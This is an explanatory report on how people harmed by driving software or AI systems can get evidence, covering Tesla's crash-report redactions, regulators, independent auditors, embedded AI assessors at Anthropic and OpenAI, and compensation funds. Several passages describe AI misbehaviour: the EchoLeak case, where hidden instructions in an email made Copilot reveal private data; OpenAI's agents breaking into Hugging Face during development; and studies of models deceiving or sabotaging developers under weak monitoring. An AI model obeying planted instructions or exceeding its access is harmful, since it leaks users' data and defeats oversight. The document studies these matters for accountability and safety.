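A company may ask to keep three fields of each report confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla redacts all three in virtually every report. Tesla redacts 99.9% of its written accounts, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert accepts that this share may reflect how many miles Tesla's customers drive with the software on, and the Ford example suggests that better crash detection also contributes.

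The remaining fields include the city, the month, the time of day, the type of road and the car's speed before the crash. Journalists at Electrek convert the time to the local time zone and look for a matching crash in police and news reports. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two matches from October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each crash, a 2020 Model 3 had stopped in a live motorway lane at night when another vehicle hit it, and its driver died. Tesla's reports give a speed of zero and show that driver assistance was engaged.

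A bereaved family could learn from this that software may have been involved, but not whether the software, the driver, or a malfunction stopped the car. They also couldn't tell whether other cars with the same software version had stopped in the same way, because Tesla withholds the version.

To justify the secrecy, Tesla argued in a court filing quoted by Electrek that competitors could use the version numbers to count each version's crashes and judge how well it worked. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter about data on eight reported crashes, adds that disclosure would reveal how its technology operates, what data it captures and how it investigates incidents.

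The Washington Post sued for the missing information under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but protects confidential business information. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarises the March 2026 ruling. The judge let the agency withhold Tesla's software versions and written accounts, partly because Tesla keeps them secret and had come to rely on the agency routinely agreeing to do so too. But the agency had not shown that revealing whether a car was in suitable conditions would harm Tesla, and it had not justified withholding other manufacturers' information. Exact crash locations would make reports much easier to match, but the judge wanted to know more before deciding whether privacy required the agency to withhold them.

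Tesla's argument about version numbers is plausible, since a rival could compare versions to learn which changes had worked. A claimant would want to make the same comparison to look for a defect. The argument is weaker for a short account of a death on a public road. The other carmakers are willing to publish their accounts, which suggests that such accounts rarely reveal much.

A claimant can't get the redacted information through a state government either, because the agency says federal law forbids it to share the confidential fields with states. In Europe, according to Popa, the Dutch authority that approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving in April 2026 also kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request.

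### What a defect investigator can demand

A federal investigator can get nearly everything a claimant would want. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, followed 62 complaints and 14 crash reports that suggested Full Self-Driving was running red lights, driving on the wrong side of the road and using the wrong lanes. The agency asked for vehicle logs, recorder data, video and police reports for every related incident, along with any lawsuits and arbitrations.

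For each crash, it also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. Tesla had to set out what the software perceived, whether that was accurate, what the car planned to do, what warnings it gave, and how the driver steered and braked. These details include much of the processed data that the EU Data Act excludes. Tesla was also asked whether it thought an attentive driver could have prevented each crash, which was the main dispute in Benavides.

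Two other requests addressed problems that claimants have had. Tesla had to report how many miles its customers had driven with the software on and with it off, so the agency could calculate how often failures occurred. Tesla also had to describe in detail how it had searched for relevant records. In Benavides, an outsider who knew how Tesla had searched could have suggested another method.

The agency gave Tesla 47 days to reply and could impose the same daily penalties that apply to late crash reports. A private claimant in Benavides waited more than a year for a much smaller set of data.

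The cyclist can prompt this process by filing a complaint with the agency, and the 62 earlier complaints show that complaints matter. But she can't make the agency open an investigation or share what it finds with her. The agency looks for defects that require a recall and doesn't decide who should compensate her. Tesla can also ask the agency to keep much of the reply confidential. A recall would still help her, because it would be public evidence that other cars had the same fault.

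### State laws on AI incidents

No US regulator publishes comparable reports about chatbots. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

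Both laws are about catastrophes. In California, critical safety incidents include the theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over one, if someone is injured as a result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An ordinary car crash or bad advice about a blood thinner would not count.

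SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for a failure to report. New York also leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Members of the public can report incidents to California's emergency services office, which will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Secrecy is easier to justify for these reports than for car crash reports, since they might explain how to steal or misuse a model, but the secrecy leaves even a person injured in a qualifying incident with no more evidence than before.

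A narrower California law, SB 243, does more for users of companion chatbots, which are designed to provide social interaction. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the figures. These figures won't show how often a chatbot failed to refer users when it should have.

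## Independent investigators and claims administrators

Regulators can see much of the information a claimant needs, but they seldom decide who deserves payment. A developer, a court or a government could instead ask an outsider to investigate a failure or decide a claim. The outsider may also have a conflict of interest, most obviously if the developer chooses and pays them. An experiment with pollution auditors in India measured the effect of this kind of arrangement.

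### Who pays the auditor

In the state of Gujarat, many factories must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, randomly placing about half under new rules. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

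Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

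Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better hiring alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the new rules changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat measurements. Repeating a measurement is also easier at a chimney than after a crash. A second investigator can check the first one's account of a crash only if the data has survived unaltered, which is one reason to deposit a log's hashes with an outsider.

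The table compares Gujarat's reformed auditors with other outside bodies. METR and Transluce are nonprofits that test AI models, and the last two rows describe compensation funds run by the American lawyer Kenneth Feinberg.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it sees | What it may publish | Who is bound by its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, new rules | Random assignment | Central fund | Factory emissions | Reports to the regulator | Nobody, but the regulator can act on them |
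| US National Transportation Safety Board | President and Senate | Taxpayers | Wreckage, witnesses, company data | Its findings and most of the evidence | Nobody |
| Chinese proposal for car crashes | Not specified | Not specified | The carmaker's data | A report on each crash | The insurer |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | METR's own funders | Internal tools, data and staff | Its findings, after redactions | Nobody |
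| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which approves the staff | Transluce's own funders | Selected models, tests and records | Results on released models, after redactions | Nobody |
| BP oil spill fund | BP, after talks with the White House | BP | Claimants' financial records | Totals | BP, with a right to appeal large awards |
| GM ignition switch fund | GM | GM | Crash and medical records | Totals | GM |

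### How accident investigators work

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash in Katy, Texas, can subpoena evidence. But it has only a few hundred employees, who can't know every aircraft and car in detail. It therefore invites manufacturers, operators and unions to join an investigation as "parties" and send technical staff. The parties' staff help collect the facts and can propose conclusions, while the board's own staff analyse the evidence. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and people with claims against a manufacturer can't join.

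This gives the manufacturer a considerable advantage, because its engineers may learn what happened long before a bereaved family does. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that reviewed the board at the board's request around 2000, warned that parties expecting a lawsuit had a conflict of interest. It recommended that the board use outside experts more.

Doing without the manufacturer is difficult, though. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, the board had to rely on Tesla's software to convert the car's recorded data into usable figures. It could check those figures against the wreckage and the road, but not against an independent reading of the same data. The board's main sanction against a party that breaks its rules is to expel it from the investigation, as it did with Tesla in 2018, but this leaves the board with less help.

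The board's recommendations are not binding. In 2017 it asked six carmakers to prevent drivers from using driver assistance on roads it wasn't designed for. Five replied, but in February 2020 the board's chairman complained that Tesla had still not formally responded after 881 days. The Key Largo crash happened during that time, on a road the system wasn't designed for.

The board also has no say over compensation. Federal law bars its conclusions about the cause of an accident from lawsuits for damages, although claimants can use its investigators' factual reports. The rule encourages companies to cooperate, because helping to find the cause is less likely to make them lose a lawsuit.

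### Investigating AI incidents

In the late 2010s, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled on the agencies that investigate transport accidents. Airliners crash rarely enough for investigators to examine every case, but chatbots and agents make mistakes constantly, so an AI board would have to choose which cases to investigate, perhaps deaths and clusters of similar failures. It would also need the power to make developers preserve logs, because logs can be deleted within days of an incident, while wreckage usually lasts longer.

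Logs alone would not be enough to establish why an agent failed. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into problems with the system itself, problems with its task or surroundings, and errors in how it handled the task. They illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. Public information shows that Copilot's filters missed the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway.

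To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning. To judge whether the repair was adequate, they would also need Microsoft's records of how it designed the filters and later changed them. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers include the exact model version and other non-sensitive details in every incident report, and keep the rest for investigators who request it. After a severe incident, investigators might rerun the system on the developer's premises.

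This framework is meant to prevent repeat failures, but a claimant would want much the same evidence. If a developer's records showed that it had weakened a filter the week before an agent leaked a customer's files, the customer would have a far stronger claim.

Methods for using such evidence are still immature. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as "nascent" in AI safety. It cites work on fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from a harm through the combinations of events that could have produced it. In that work, a language model suggested possible causes from written incident reports. This could help investigators decide what to look for, but they can't learn the cause from a report that omits it.

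### A Chinese proposal that links investigation to payment

Kang Leishan, the legal scholar who wants an independent referee for crashes involving driving software, described a procedure to 薛. The carmaker would supply the data, a third party would write the report, and an insurer would pay based on that report. A regulator would supervise the process. Traffic authorities, insurers and carmakers would agree on the technical measures in advance.

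This proposal is one of the few that cover every step from the log to the owner's payment. It would also suit guarantees like BYD's. But the article doesn't say who would choose or pay the third party. If carmakers did, the investigators would have the same reason to please them as Gujarat's auditors had to please factories. Assigning investigators at random and paying them from a common fund would avoid this.

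The third party would also see only the data the carmaker supplied. Zhou Yanfang, who heads a research centre at the insurer China Pacific, proposes a national platform for exchanging driving and insurance data. If cars sent their crash data to the platform automatically, the carmaker could not choose afterwards which data to share.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic

AI companies have begun to let outsiders investigate from inside. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" to embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within the company. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic gave the team's six members equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees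 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive information.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. METR therefore lacks the financial motive that auditors had under Gujarat's old system. But it depends on companies for access and can't do the assessments without it.

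METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, conducted under older terms, show what even limited access can reveal. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. They had the internal version of the report but not the new employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

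A second comparison concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which the public report put at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was probably too high, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. "Below two" was a defensible summary, but readers of the public report could not tell how close to two Anthropic thought the figure was.

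Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic on a separate assessment of the same subject and interviewed staff about 15 times. This time the public learned much less about the reasons for METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up competitors' work. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the gaps, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing but still have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed.

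METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that comparable ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company, and that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a bank can't revoke its supervisors' authority.

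METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. METR (2026) criticised an earlier risk report for inadequate evidence and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative. But nobody knows how METR would behave if Anthropic threatened to end its access over a much more damaging finding.

### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

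Transluce's staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

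Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it would be a poor rule for investigating a claim. If a Tesla engineer had quietly told an investigator that the Benavides data was still on a server, the investigator would have needed Tesla's confirmation or the data itself to publish that under this rule.

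Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Goodfire's role differs in that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

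The case for letting outsiders into AI companies is that some failures happen long before a product goes on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

These assessors study whether models might deceive or sabotage their developers, and whether the developers would notice. They don't decide compensation or investigate whether ChatGPT contributed to a particular teenager's death, and their agreements give the teenager's family no right to anything they see. But a company that lets outside assessors read an unreleased model's reasoning can't easily argue that no outsider could safely read the log of a single incident.

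### Kenneth Feinberg and the BP oil spill

Companies have also paid outsiders to decide claims. In June 2010, under pressure from the White House, BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for losses from the Deepwater Horizon spill. Kenneth Feinberg, who had run the federal fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, took over claims from BP's own offices that August. His organisation, the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, paid over $6 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses in about 18 months.

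BP paid Feinberg's law firm $850,000 a month, and later $1.25 million a month. Individuals who gave up the right to sue could accept $5,000, and businesses $25,000, without further proof of loss. Claimants who wanted more had to document their losses. They could appeal within the scheme only if their award exceeded $250,000, while BP could appeal awards above $500,000. Anyone who rejected an offer could still go to court or apply to a federal fund.

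Feinberg described himself as independent. Lawyers for people suing BP objected, and in February 2011 the federal judge Carl Barbier largely agreed. Barbier accepted that BP had left decisions on individual claims to Feinberg, but noted that BP had appointed him without consulting the claimants or the court, was paying him to carry out its own legal duties, and benefited when claimants gave up their right to sue. Barbier ordered BP and Feinberg to stop calling him "neutral" or completely "independent", and to tell claimants that he was acting for BP and that they could consult a lawyer.

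The ruling left Feinberg in charge and did not find his awards unfair. The ruling mattered because people who believe an offer comes from a neutral judge are less likely to seek advice before signing. An outside audit later led to another $64 million for about 7,300 claimants whom the facility had wrongly refused or underpaid. This was about 1% of the facility's total payments, which suggests that most decisions followed its rules, but not that the rules were generous enough.

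A court-supervised settlement replaced the facility in 2012. BP still paid, but the court appointed the new administrator, Patrick Juneau. BP soon accused Juneau of paying businesses for losses that the spill had not caused. The courts accepted part of its complaint about how he calculated losses, but Judge Barbier refused BP's request to remove him. A company that pays for independent decisions therefore risks paying claims it considers invalid, which helps explain why few companies volunteer to do so.

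### General Motors' ignition switches

Feinberg's fund for General Motors (GM) is a closer precedent for AI claims because he had to decide what caused individual crashes. In 2014 GM recalled about 2.6 million cars with ignition switches that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine's power and disabling the airbags. GM had known of problems with the switch for about a decade. It hired Feinberg to decide the claims, set no limit on total payments, and gave up any right to appeal his decisions.

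Claimants could submit police reports, medical records, photographs and event data recorder readings. Feinberg approved 399 of 4,343 claims, covering 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and GM paid about $595 million. When the fund opened, GM had linked the switches to 13 deaths. Part of the difference comes from Feinberg's lower standard of proof, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Still, GM's count would have been a very poor guide to how many families deserved payment.

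GM chose and paid Feinberg, just as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. But a factory could drop an auditor the next year and hire a more obliging one, whereas GM had publicly committed to accepting whatever Feinberg decided. He still had some reason to please companies that might hire him for the next fund. GM's decision to give up its right to appeal was therefore more valuable to claimants than any statement that he was independent.

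Much of the dispute was also settled before either fund began. BP was legally responsible for the spill's damage, and GM had admitted that the switch was defective. An AI developer, by contrast, will often deny that its software was defective. An administrator would then need engineers and the power to demand the developer's logs and the records of similar incidents. Without that power, even a court-appointed administrator would have to rely on whatever the developer chose to provide.

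### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Few people can interpret these records, and many of them work for developers or hope to. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and it covered one question about one company. METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer but also reduce the number of available experts.

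Outsiders create security risks too, since every additional person with access could leak or lose a secret. METR limits this risk by sorting information into six levels. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Someone investigating a claim would usually need much less access. To decide whether a car braked, an engineer needs that car's data and perhaps the results from similar crashes, not the software's source code or plans for the next model.

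Examining every small claim would cost more than the claims are worth. Gujarat's repeat measurements suggest a cheaper method, which is to check a random sample. Suppose a developer refuses 4,000 small claims a year, 400 of them wrongly, and an outside engineer charges $3,000 to examine each one. Checking them all would cost $12 million. Checking 200 at random would cost $600,000 and would usually uncover between 12 and 28 wrongful refusals, enough to reveal a problem. The developer could then be required to reopen the other refusals at its own expense. The check would work only if someone other than the developer picked the 200 claims and the engineer's fee didn't depend on the findings.
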